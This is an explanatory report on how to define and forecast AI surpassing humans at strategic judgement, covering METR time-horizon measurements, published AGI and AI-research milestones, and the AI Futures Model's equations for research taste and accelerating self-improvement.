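# Capability thresholds for AI to outperform humans in open-ended strategic judgement

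## What strategic judgement is, and what it means to surpass it

Strategic judgement is choosing goals and major commitments when nobody supplies the options in advance, the outcome is uncertain and feedback is slow. Company boards exercise it when they decide which business to be in, research directors when they pick a programme to fund for ten years, and governments when they commit to a railway or a weapons system. Whether AI could do this better than people became a practical question with large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and can work on problems stated in ordinary words. Many forecasts of advanced AI depend on the answer. A system that was better than people at judging what is worth doing could direct research or investment, while one without that skill can only carry out what people have already chosen.

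Forecasters usually frame the question as a capability threshold, which is a stated level of performance on a stated kind of task, measured against a stated human comparison. The kind of task needs defining first, and business scholars have done much of that work. *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (Allen and McDonald, 2026) describes strategic decisions as commitments of resources and courses of action that shape long-term performance, such as entering a new market or funding long-term research. It lists five features that make these decisions unusually hard. The parts of a decision depend on one another, so the right price for a product changes with the size of the factory that makes it. The stakes are high. The commitments run over several periods, and the firm can only partly undo them (a half-built plant sells for less than it cost). Feedback is late and noisy. The uncertainty is deep because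 the situation has no clear precedent and no rule covers it.

Chess resembles strategic judgement in that the pieces depend on one another and players cannot take back a move. But the rules fix the goal and the legal moves, and the result is known within hours and beyond dispute. Allen and McDonald point out that the systems which overtook human experts at chess, Go and the computer game StarCraft II could train on millions of past plays. Coding tasks can also be scored clearly, since a programmer can write tests that the finished code must pass. A decision to enter a market has no such test. An entry that fails may still have been a good bet, and the firm never sees what would have happened if it had stayed out. These tasks differ in verifiability, meaning how credibly, cheaply and quickly anyone can score a decision as good or bad.

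### Four abilities in one decision

Strategic judgement involves at least four abilities, and a system could be strong in some and weak in others.

One part of strategic judgement is predicting outcomes. This includes both strategic foresight, which is predicting which of several courses or ventures will turn out better, and plain forecasting, and it is possible to be good at one but not the other. *Can AI Do Strategy?*, the introductory essay to a special issue of the journal *Strategy Science*, distinguishes predicting what will happen if things go on as they are from predicting what an action would cause. Its example is the delivery company DoorDash. Analysts there might notice that customers with discount coupons buy more and conclude that the company should hand out coupons freely, even though coupons change the behaviour of only some customers. A model could forecast orders accurately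 from the coupon data and still give advice that wastes money on coupons for the other customers.

Choosing among given options requires both predictions and a view of what is worth having. In the business simulation that Allen and McDonald use to test language models, the score combines total profit, total revenue and the final revenue from a new technology. A manager who cared only about profit would rank the same runs differently, and better predictions would not settle which ranking is right.

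Inventing options is another separate task. A board with three plans may need a fourth that nobody has thought of. *Can AI Do Strategy?* ranks this as the most difficult task on its scale, where the strategist starts from a desired outcome and works out what would have to cause it.

Strategic judgement also includes the ability to choose which problem to work on, which is a large part of what researchers call research taste. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* describes how work at the company changes with seniority. A new employee fixes a fault that someone else has identified, a more experienced one receives a goal and designs the approach, and the most senior decide what the team should build next quarter. Anthropic reports that its Claude models can take a loosely specified problem and find their own method, but that large gaps remain when they have to choose goals. The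 company is assessing its own product, though an admission of weakness is probably more credible than a claim of strength.

Creative decisions draw on all four abilities and do not require a fifth. A publisher choosing among manuscripts is comparing given options and forecasting how readers will respond. A screenwriter who finds a new ending has invented an option, and a composer who gives up symphonies for film music has changed the problem. Creative decisions are awkward to score because sales, prizes and critical esteem diverge, and people disagree about which of them counts. A system that writes a thousand decent plots has shown that it can invent options, but not that it can tell which plot deserves two years of a director's time.

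### What a claim to surpass people has to state

The claim that AI is better than people at strategy is too vague to check unless it specifies a task, a human benchmark, a success rate and the AI's role.

The human bar is the person or group an AI system is compared with. This may be average practitioners, recognised experts, the best individual, or the best group, such as a team that pools its estimates. It may also be people who use AI themselves. That bar rises as models improve, because a better model also makes its users better, and a system surpasses it only when the human partner no longer adds anything. In practice, researchers use whichever people are available. Allen and McDonald compared their models with the past results of 249 MBA students at one American business school, who have some training in strategy but are not leading strategists.

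Some research uses expert opinion rather than outcomes as the standard. Allen and McDonald cite a finding that ratings of start-up strategies by GPT-3.5, a 2022 OpenAI model, correlated at 0.52 with expert judges' scores. Such agreement can show that a model resembles the experts but not that it surpasses them, because the model would score lower for disagreeing with them even when its judgement was better.

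The success rate a system needs depends on the purpose. Being right 55% of the time can be enough for an investor with hundreds of small stakes, but not for a firm about to make one irreversible move. The system's role may be that of an adviser, whose recommendation a person accepts or rejects, or an actor, which commits the money itself. Delegation means giving a system the right to decide. *Can AI Do Strategy?* separates it from capability, whereas the levels of driving automation combine the two. An organisation may refuse to delegate to a capable system, or delegate to a poor one.

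Suppose a maker of hospital beds that sells only in Germany is considering entering Poland. Before relying on an AI system, the board runs a prospective test, in which everyone records predictions before the outcome can be known, so the system cannot have seen the answer in training. The board picks fifty pairs of market entries that comparable firms have just begun, and asks which entry in each pair will have earned more after three years. Three years later, the system turns out to have picked the winner in 33 pairs (66%), a typical manager in 28 (56%) and the firm's best forecaster in 37 (74%). On this test, the system outperformed the average practitioner but not the best individual.

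Even the pass is weak evidence. With fifty pairs, the standard error on the difference between the system and the typical manager is about ten percentage points if their errors are independent, which is as large as the system's lead. The board also has to wait three years for this result, and by then the developer has probably replaced the model several times.

Suppose the board goes on to ask the system about Poland. The system ranks the board's plans (exporting, a joint venture, a local plant) and makes a sensible case for the joint venture. The head of sales, who has spent a month talking to hospital administrators, objects that hospitals in both countries now want to rent beds, while the firm only sells them. The firm's problem is how it charges, and entering a new country will not fix that. The system had the sales records but did not identify this problem. It may be as good as any manager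 at the firm at advising on given options, but it did worse than an experienced insider at deciding which problem to work on. It has not been tested as an actor, which would mean controlling the budget when, for example, a Polish rival cuts prices in the eighth month.

### The time horizon, and why it is not a measure of judgement

Much of the argument about when AI will reach such thresholds relies on the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR pays professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, or uses an estimate where it lacks reliable ones. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped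 line that relates the chance of success to the length of the task. If *t* is the human time, the fitted chance is 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), where *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls off. The horizon measures difficulty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it is not the time for which a model can run unattended, and that models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

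On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Anthropic quotes METR's reading as "at least" 16 hours. The test had too few hard tasks left, since only 31 of the 228 in the suite METR (2026) released in January would take a person an estimated eight hours or more. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's evidence in November using a suite with much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites the news site The Information and puts the horizon of recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at about a human working week, doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

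The trend in AI time horizons is more certain than any single estimate. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, but *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), reworked the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, putting a 40-hour estimate anywhere between about 17 and 92 hours. Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long differ little in difficulty for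 AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Even if the figure were exact, it would describe tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that METR designs to be self-contained and well-specified, with success criteria that a computer can check. Someone else has chosen the problem and decided what counts as solving it. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's researchers acknowledging that automatic scoring tends to reduce open-endedness and "the need for sensible value judgments". The tasks also involve no other agents, few require the model to economise on a scarce resource, and very few penalise a mistake, whereas a company entering a market faces rivals, a limited budget and penalties for its mistakes. The human baseline is also a low bar for strategic judgement. METR's contractors are skilled, with about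 five years of relevant experience on average, but they come to each task with little background, much as a new hire would, and background is a large part of what a senior strategist offers.

The length of a task is also different from the delay before feedback. A board can make a decision in an afternoon and wait five years to find out whether it was right. A model that can complete month-long tasks might do all the analysis for that meeting and still be no better than the directors at making the decision.

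In its November update, METR tried to examine this gap directly by asking models to design new AI evaluations, which its staff then scored. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal adds that Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's model of September 2026, reached "borderline above the bar" on the design task, where every model a year earlier had fallen clearly below it. The weakness is real, but it may not last. There were few judgement tasks, and whether METR's staff would use a design is an absolute standard that people may often miss too.

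Evidence from ordinary work points the same way. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that models manage far shorter tasks in real research than the benchmark trend implies. Faisal reports Naam's figures, at an 80% success rate, as about nine minutes at Google and an adjusted 16 minutes at OpenAI, against extrapolations 33 and 41 times as long. However, real work is untidy, and a model may fail because it lacks a project's history rather than because its judgement is poor. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that the recent speed-up in AI progress is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train on the results. It cautions that the speed-up may not extend to tasks that are harder to verify.

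Forecasters, AI developers and strategy scholars interpret this gap in four ways, some of them compatible. One view is that judgement improves along with other capabilities, so systems that master long technical tasks will eventually master choosing tasks as well. Another is that human strategists set a low bar because they are biased and often wrong, and a system only has to be less biased and wrong less often. Some scholars disagree with both views, arguing that prediction from past data cannot yield strategy because the most valuable strategies rest on a belief about the world that the data do not yet support. The fourth view is that a system surpasses people only when it can carry a commitment through and an organisation has good grounds for letting it decide.

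## How much judgement published AI milestones require

Most published milestones for advanced AI do not mention strategic judgement. They describe what a system produces or how much human work it can take over, so the reader has to infer how much judgement they require. This can range from very little, for a system that carries out research tasks a person has already specified, to more than any living person has. Dates for these milestones run from September 2026 into the next century, partly because the milestones are worded differently.

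### Automating AI research

OpenAI says it has already reached one of the milestones that require the least judgement. *Research acceleration* (2026), its September account of work inside its own laboratory, claims that it has an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Such a system chooses its methods, but people define the task. OpenAI adds that people still set the company's research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Fortune (2026) presented this as OpenAI stressing that humans remain in charge, though the continued human role may also reflect a limit of the system.

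OpenAI's next goal is an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026), chief executive Sam Altman first gave both deadlines in October 2025. The researcher would "work under human supervision" to advance deep learning and alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend). OpenAI does not say who would choose the line of research. Its description would fit both a system that only tests a human director's ideas and one that tells the director which ideas to abandon.

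OpenAI has a way to separate strategic judgement from other research work. It sorts its agents' work using a scheme from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, which lists more than sixty research tasks in six categories and rates how far AI automates each. The first phase in OpenAI's version, "Decide", covers what to work on, what to continue and where to allocate resources. A target for that phase alone would be a threshold for strategic judgement.

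In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, proposed in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that AI research should count as fully automated if dismissing all technical staff at the leading company would slow its progress on relevant benchmarks by less than 25%. She pictured people still giving broad goals, such as "develop more sample-efficient optimization algorithms", to teams of thousands of AI agents. Each goal would take several person-years of human work, so the agents would have to choose experiments, interpret them and give up on dead ends, which together make up most of research taste. People would still choose the broad goals, although the company would have dismissed those best able to do so. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) described the same milestone more strictly, as AI doing all the ideation and implementation with "no humans necessary".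 Cotra put the chance of reaching it by the end of 2026 at 10%, and thought it would take a surprising amount of progress on "research judgment" and "creativity".

Cotra's test measures progress, so a system could pass it with worse judgement than the people it replaced if it made up for poor choices by doing more work. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (Redwood Research, 2026; SWE means software engineering), Ryan Greenblatt says he believes that much current progress in AI comes from fairly uninteresting research, which very fast engineers without great taste could speed up a lot. Doing more work helps less when each experiment uses a lot of computing power. Greenblatt thinks that to use expensive resources better than the top human experts, an AI would effectively need research taste at least as good as theirs, which he thinks is at least several years away. Cotra's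 test therefore requires more judgement when computing power is scarcer.

In a later Planned Obsolescence post, Cotra replaced the single cut-off with three milestones. AI reaches adequacy in a field when it can make any progress without people. It reaches parity when removing the AI would slow the field more than removing the people, and supremacy when removing the people would speed the field up. Suppose a laboratory makes 100 units of progress a year, and would make 20 without its people and 15 without its AI. It has reached parity, even though losing the people would cut its progress by 80%. It would have to make more than 75 units without them to pass the 25% test, and more than 100 to reach supremacy. People would have nothing useful to add at supremacy, but a laboratory at parity could still depend on them for every important decision about direction.

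AI developers also put thresholds for AI research in their safety frameworks, the documents in which they commit to stronger safeguards as models improve. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" level if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It reaches "Critical" if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets the company develop new generations of models five times as fast as in 2024 for several months. The mid-2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set one threshold at fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and a higher one at a dramatic acceleration in the rate of scaling. Assistants and new recruits mostly work on problems that others have chosen, so the lower thresholds require little strategic judgement. The upper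 thresholds measure speed, except for OpenAI's superhuman research scientist. Speed suits a safety framework because very fast AI research may be dangerous whoever directs it, but a model could reach the speed thresholds without being a good judge of what to research.

### Outperforming people across occupations

Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) cover a much wider range of work. OpenAI's is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The word "most" is vague. Cotra reports in Planned Obsolescence that the policy writer Dean Ball thought Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's November 2025 model, had already met this definition, and that she and others disagreed. Strategic decisions are a small share of paid work, so a system could meet the definition without being able to make them.

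The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a more exact milestone. To count as AGI, a commercially available system must be able to outperform the "90th percentile professional human employee in every primarily non-physical occupation" on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The comparison is with human performance in 2025, so the standard does not rise as professionals get better AI tools. "Every" occupation presumably includes chief executives, research directors and film producers, so the milestone demands a lot of judgement. But the 90% rule allows a system to fail at a tenth of the tasks, and these could include the decisions that matter most. At the hospital-bed firm, for example, deciding whether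 to sell or rent beds might take up only a week of the chief executive's year.

AI Impacts, a research group, surveys machine-learning researchers about when "high-level machine intelligence" will exist, which it defines as unaided machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This includes tasks that require strategic judgement. The 2,778 researchers in its 2023 survey gave a combined estimate of a 50% chance that this will happen by 2047.

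The survey also includes creative milestones, such as a song that listeners could not tell from a new one by a popular musician, and a novel good enough for the *New York Times* best-seller list. Imitating a musician requires little judgement about what is worth writing, because the musician's existing songs provide the target. Writing a best-seller requires either some sense of what readers will want or luck, since a system that wrote ten thousand novels might get one onto the list without being able to predict which.

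Cotra's "top-human-expert-dominating AI" is the milestone that most clearly includes strategy. In the January edition of Planned Obsolescence, she defined it as a system that could take on "ambitious long-term goals" in any field and do better than the best human expert in it, for about the same time and money. It would be better at statecraft than Henry Kissinger and better at entrepreneurship than the reader's favourite technology executive. She gave it a 5% chance of arriving by the end of 2026. Someone else could still supply the goal, but pursuing such an ambitious one would involve so many smaller choices of direction that the system would need nearly all of strategic judgement.

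### Scales that grade ability by level

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, grades AI from 1 to 5 on nine abilities, with 5 equivalent to human level. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) sets out the definitions. Three of the nine are relevant to strategic judgement.

- Creativity means producing valuable, novel and surprising work with intent, and includes assessing the merit of one's own work.
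- Problem solving means multi-step reasoning, including prediction and counterfactual thinking, and the grade depends partly on the range of alternatives a system considers.
- Metacognition and critical thinking mean evaluating one's own reasoning, knowing how confident to be and picking out the relevant information.

The best systems of late 2024 scored 3 for creativity and 2 for each of the others, but those grades are almost two years old. The scale stops at human level, so it cannot measure how far a system surpasses people. Its nine abilities also leave out choosing goals, which appears instead in the OECD's scenarios for 2030. In one scenario, progress continues at its recent pace and people still give AI systems "high level directions and bounds". In another, progress accelerates and the systems pursue "broad strategic goals that they can reflect upon and revise if circumstances change".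 Hobbs and colleagues consider both plausible, along with two slower scenarios, and do not assign probabilities.

Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* (2023) included levels above the typical person, graded against skilled adults. "Competent" meant the 50th percentile, "expert" the 90th, "virtuoso" the 99th, and "superhuman" outperforming everyone. On that scale, AGI as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it is roughly an expert in every office job.

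The DeepMind paper *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) extended the range of milestones. It uses AGI for a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and ASI (artificial superintelligence) for one that beats large groups of experts at virtually everything. To illustrate the scale, it describes tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology. An ASI would have to outperform these experts in perhaps a tenth of the time.

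They also considered defining ASI as a system that performs as well alone as with a large group of people helping it, which is close to Cotra's supremacy. They decided against this, partly because it could suggest that people had become obsolete, when people would still be needed to get results that people find worthwhile. On that view, even an ASI depends on people to decide what is worth having, which is part of strategic judgement.

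| Milestone | Definition | Latest date or forecast | Judgement required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated research intern | Does well-defined research tasks under human direction | OpenAI claims it as of September 2026 | Choosing methods for a set task |
| Automated AI researcher | Advances deep learning and alignment under human supervision | OpenAI target: March 2028 | Not specified |
| OpenAI safety thresholds (2025) | High: like a mid-career engineer assisting every researcher. Critical: superhuman research scientist, or five times the 2024 pace | No date | High: little. Critical: a great deal for the scientist, possibly little for the pace |
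| Anthropic safety thresholds (2025) | Automates an entry-level researcher; dramatically accelerates scaling | No date | Little for the first, unclear for the second |
| AI research parity | Losing the AI would slow research more than losing the people | Cotra's median: early 2030. Greenblatt's: early 2031 | Possibly little |
| Full automation of AI research | Dismissing all technical staff slows progress by less than 25% | Cotra: 10% by end of 2026 | All but the broadest goals, unless volume makes up for poor choices |
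| AI research supremacy | Removing people speeds research up | Cotra: within about a year of parity | People have nothing useful to add |
| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | Beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on 90% of tasks | Median 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters, if before 2100 | That of a very good professional, with a tenth of tasks exempt |
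| High-level machine intelligence | Does every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047 (2023 survey) | Better than human workers at every strategic task |
| Top-human-expert-dominating AI | Beats the leading expert at ambitious long-term goals in any domain | Cotra: 5% by end of 2026 | Better than the best individual, though others may set the goal |
| OECD level 5 | Human-level on each of nine abilities | Plausible by 2030 if progress accelerates | Human-level reasoning and creativity, with no grade for choosing goals |
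| ASI (DeepMind) | Beats large groups of experts at virtually everything | No date | Better than the best group |

### Why the dates differ so much

The effect of the definition is easier to see when the same forecasters answer questions about different milestones. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of experts. The median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, but did not expect AGI until 2050. The same panel gave both forecasts within a few weeks, so the twenty-year gap must come from how much harder they think AGI is. However, they may expect less than twenty years to pass between the two milestones. Greenblatt notes that when forecasts have a long tail of late dates, the difference between two medians is larger than the median time between the events. His own medians for parity and top-expert-dominating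 AI are about 3.5 years apart, but if parity comes before 2035, he expects top-expert-dominating AI about 1.75 years later.

Wording can also change a forecast when the milestone itself is nearly the same. Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts gave a date of 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than humans, but 2116 for machines that could take over every occupation. A machine that could do every task could presumably do every job, so it is hard to justify the 69-year gap by any real difference between the milestones.

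Cotra estimates in Planned Obsolescence that changing the definition of powerful AI can double or triple the median forecast for people who expect it within a few years. The definition matters less for Greenblatt, who gives a 30% chance of parity in AI research by the end of 2028 and about 26% for full automation, meaning that dismissing all human staff would slow progress by only about 5%. Full automation is a far higher bar than parity, but his estimate for it is only four points lower, presumably because he expects AI to improve very quickly once it reaches parity. Definitions matter most for people who expect a long wait between AI doing most of the work and AI having good judgement.

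People who use the same definition can still disagree widely, though Cotra and Greenblatt are only about a year apart on AI research parity. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debated when AI would be self-sufficient, meaning it could maintain and expand its own hardware if people disappeared. Cotra thought this more likely than not within ten years, while Lee's median was 50 years and he gave it less than a 10% chance within 20. Lee argued that anything in the physical world takes longer than people expect, as he had seen with self-driving cars, so the disagreement had little to do with judgement. Two members of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagree about when the automated coder will arrive, partly because of what one calls a "pure vibes-level difference".

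Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* interprets Anthropic's forecast as implying that AI will be able to fully or almost fully automate AI research, and expects the forecast to be clearly proven wrong by mid-2027. This can be checked within months, whereas most of these disagreements will take years to settle.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) measured how much experts still disagree when they all answer the same questions. About half of the variation in their forecasts came from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Standardising the definitions would therefore leave much of the spread. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed five groups of forecasters and found that all had moved their dates earlier in recent years, but that none was especially reliable.

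### Whether there is a single level to reach

Using a single milestone, such as human-level AI, to stand for many thresholds assumes that abilities rise roughly together. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject this assumption in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and no correct way to list or weight them, so two equally reasonable indexes could give the same system very different scores. In people, skill at IQ-test puzzles may go with wider abilities, but that doesn't show that the same is true of AI. AI systems already combine superhuman performance in some areas with mistakes that few people would make, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect this to continue.

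If they are right, a system could reach any of the general milestones and still be poor at choosing commitments, or be an excellent strategist before reaching any of them. Just as optical illusions don't prove that people cannot see, a ridiculous mistake in a board paper would not prove that the system had poor judgement overall.

Genewein and colleagues at DeepMind defend the idea of a continuum with the Legg-Hutter score, a theoretical measure of intelligence. It adds up an agent's expected reward *V* in every computable environment, weighting each by 2^(−*K*), where *K* is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment. This gives a single scale, though they accept that real systems may be far ahead of people on some tasks and behind on others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel object that the weighting is itself a choice. It favours simple environments, so a market with rivals,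 regulators and changeable customers would get almost no weight.

A more practical reason to use a single level is that it helps with forecasting. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks (37 in January 2026) into one number. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra noted that the top score was then 154, predicted 169 by the end of the year, and used this to estimate scores on individual tests, such as about 85% on the easier tiers of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. In September, Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 167, so her prediction for the index looks close so far. Such an index can be useful even if its weights are arbitrary, as long as the abilities it covers tend to rise together. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument allows for this, since they claim that a single scale loses much information only to the extent that abilities are weakly correlated.

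It is harder to establish whether strategic judgement rises with the rest, because benchmarks need answers that someone can score soon after the test. Greenblatt finds that taste and judgement are improving substantially more slowly than AI's general ability to carry out tasks. A forecaster could still use the index to predict judgement if the relationship were reliable, for example if judgement rose by one step for every three steps in the index. A greater problem is that, in his view, taste does not currently carry over well from one field to another. A board could then infer little about a model's taste in markets from its taste in software, whatever its overall score.

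## The view that judgement improves along with other capabilities

On this view, judgement is one skill among many. It improves, as coding and mathematics have, when developers add computing power, better algorithms and more data. Greenblatt finds that taste improves more slowly than AI's other abilities, but slow improvement can still be reliable. It would then delay the day when AI surpasses people at strategy but not prevent it.

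Anthropic makes an informal version of this argument in its June 2026 essay, suggesting that research taste may be an ability that AI systems "fail at for a time, then get good at", as happened with explaining jokes, theory of mind and solving linguistic riddles. That history is a good reason to doubt claims that AI will never acquire a particular qualitative skill. It is weaker evidence that AI will become good at choosing commitments, because readers can immediately judge an explanation of a joke but not whether a research programme deserves ten years of funding.

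Anthropic also has evidence from its staff's work. In May 2026 Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks, up from 26% six months earlier, as judged by another Claude model. In one such task, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude took about two hours to find the obscure debugging setting responsible. The engineer had left the method open, but the goal of stopping the crashes was clear to everyone. Another test comes closer to measuring judgement. Newer models proposed better next steps for research sessions than older models did, though people had already chosen what to investigate.

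Anthropic says it is "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods and architectures could produce the ability to choose which problems to work on. It accepts that more computing power and data might never supply the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one. Developers would then need a new idea, such as a replacement for the Transformer, the design behind all the leading models. Anthropic thinks such a stall is unlikely because every ability it can measure has so far followed the same upward curve. But this is a better reason to expect progress in coding than in judgement, since the most important parts of judgement are the hardest to measure.

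### How the AI Futures Model works

The most explicit form of the view is the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a set of equations for how AI speeds up its own development. Its central quantity is effective compute, the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If better algorithms let a developer train an equally good model with half the computing power, effective compute doubles without any new chips. In the model, both coding ability and research taste rise with effective compute. The modellers therefore assume that judgement in AI research improves along with coding ability, and they use the equations to work out how fast.

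The first stage ends with the automated coder, which can replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI project. In the December 2025 version, the modellers estimate when it will arrive by extending METR's time-horizon trend to a length that they guess would be enough. They adjust the trend for a possible slowdown in spending on chips and staff, and for the help that AI already gives its developers. They also expect each doubling of the horizon to become easier, because an AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which steady exponential growth would never reach.

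Research taste improves in the second stage. Automating the coding lets a laboratory run experiments faster, while better taste lets it choose better experiments and learn more from them. This stage ends with the superhuman AI researcher, which can fully automate AI research and has the taste of a staff whose members are all as good as the best researcher. Its arrival depends on how good the automated coder's initial taste is, how quickly that taste improves, and how much a shortage of computing power for experiments slows progress.

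Members of the same group made an earlier forecast, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), for *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress published in April 2025. It defined a "superhuman coder" as a system that does coding tasks 30 times as fast as a company's best engineer, with 30 times as many copies running as the company has engineers. The definition includes carrying out experiments but not coming up with ideas or setting priorities, so it requires no research taste. Lifland and Jurkovic still expected the first such system to have research taste at least as good as that of the median researcher at a leading company.

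Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, found a similar link when he checked the newer model. With his settings, AI matches the taste of the median AI-company researcher in May 2030, at about the time it makes coding ten times as fast. He thought that sounded about right. This shows that the settings agree with his intuition, but it is not independent evidence that the two skills arrive together.

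In the third stage, AI research no longer needs people and the systems improve themselves. The modellers track three milestones:

- A superintelligent AI researcher is twice as far above the best researcher at the leading project as that person is above the median one.
- Top-human-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is twice as far above the best humans as they are above the median professional, again at virtually all cognitive tasks.

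This version of ASI is easier to reach than Genewein and colleagues' version, which has to beat large groups of experts.

### What exceptional taste would be worth

The model measures taste by how much value a researcher gets from each experiment. The median researcher at the leading project scores 1. In the December version, the median estimate for a top researcher, at the 99.9th percentile, is 3.7. Taste grows by the same factor with every standard deviation (a measure of how far someone is from the average), so that

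*T* = 3.7^(*s*/3.1)

where *T* is taste and *s* is the number of standard deviations above the median. The 99.9th percentile is 3.1 standard deviations up, and each one multiplies taste by about 1.5. For an AI system, *s* rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, at a rate that the modellers call the taste slope.

A simplified example places the top researcher 3 standard deviations above the median. A superintelligent AI researcher has to be twice as far above the top researcher as the top researcher is above the median, so it sits at 9 standard deviations. Taste multiplies by 3.7 with every 3 standard deviations, so the system's taste is 3.7 × 3.7 × 3.7, or about 51 times the median researcher's. If a median researcher needed 50 experiments to find one useful improvement, the top researcher would need about 14, and the system would find one with almost every experiment.

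The example also suggests why taste might have an upper limit. Once nearly every experiment succeeds, better taste can help only by leading to larger improvements. The modellers include such a limit in their simulations, so taste far above the human range grows more slowly than the formula implies.

Better taste raises effective compute, which improves taste again. The AI Futures Project describes a "taste-only singularity", in which this loop makes each doubling in the speed of AI research take less time than the one before, with no extra coding or computing power. This happens only if taste improves fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Suppose that each time effective compute doubles, taste doubles *m* times and the research effort needed for a given proportional gain in efficiency doubles *β* times. Each doubling in research speed then takes 2^(*β*/*m* −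 1) times as long as the last, so the process accelerates only if *m* is greater than *β*.

In the December model's median case, *m* is 0.248, so taste doubles each time effective compute grows about sixteenfold. *β* is 0.315, so further gains become about 2.4 times as hard to find over the same growth. Because difficulty grows more than taste, the next doubling takes about 20% longer, and no singularity follows. A singularity would follow if taste doubled with every ninefold increase in effective compute. In 38% of the simulations, which draw the uncertain values at random, the doublings get faster.

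Three forecasters using the same model differ on whether improving taste would be enough to set off an acceleration, because they estimate its inputs differently. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that Eli Lifland had raised his median taste slope from 2.1 to 2.3, and his estimate of the top researcher's advantage from 3.7 to 4. Kokotajlo's values were 3 and 4, and those of their colleague Brendan Halstead were 2.69 and 4.35. If only those two numbers change in the December median case, each doubling takes about 7% longer than the last with Lifland's values, about 8% less time with Halstead's and about 11% less with Kokotajlo's.

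Progress could still be fast without a taste-only singularity, because companies keep buying chips and better coding helps a little. In December, Lifland gave a 60% chance that ASI would follow the automated coder within three years. The model gave 43% with his settings. He raised that figure mainly because the simulations leave out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy.

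### How good the evidence for the numbers is

Very limited evidence supports the exponential formula within the human range. In a survey of twelve people, the gain in taste per standard deviation was about the same between the 90th percentile and the top as between the median and the top. If taste instead followed a straight line through the same two points, rising by 0.9 with each standard deviation, the top researcher would still score 3.7, but the system at 9 standard deviations would score about 9 instead of 51.

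No data could settle which line is right at that level, because fewer than one person in a billion billion is 9 standard deviations above the median in a normal distribution. The AI Futures Project imagines researchers from an unlimited number of parallel Earths and asks what fraction of them the AI would beat. This defines the number, but nobody can observe what a researcher at that level would achieve.

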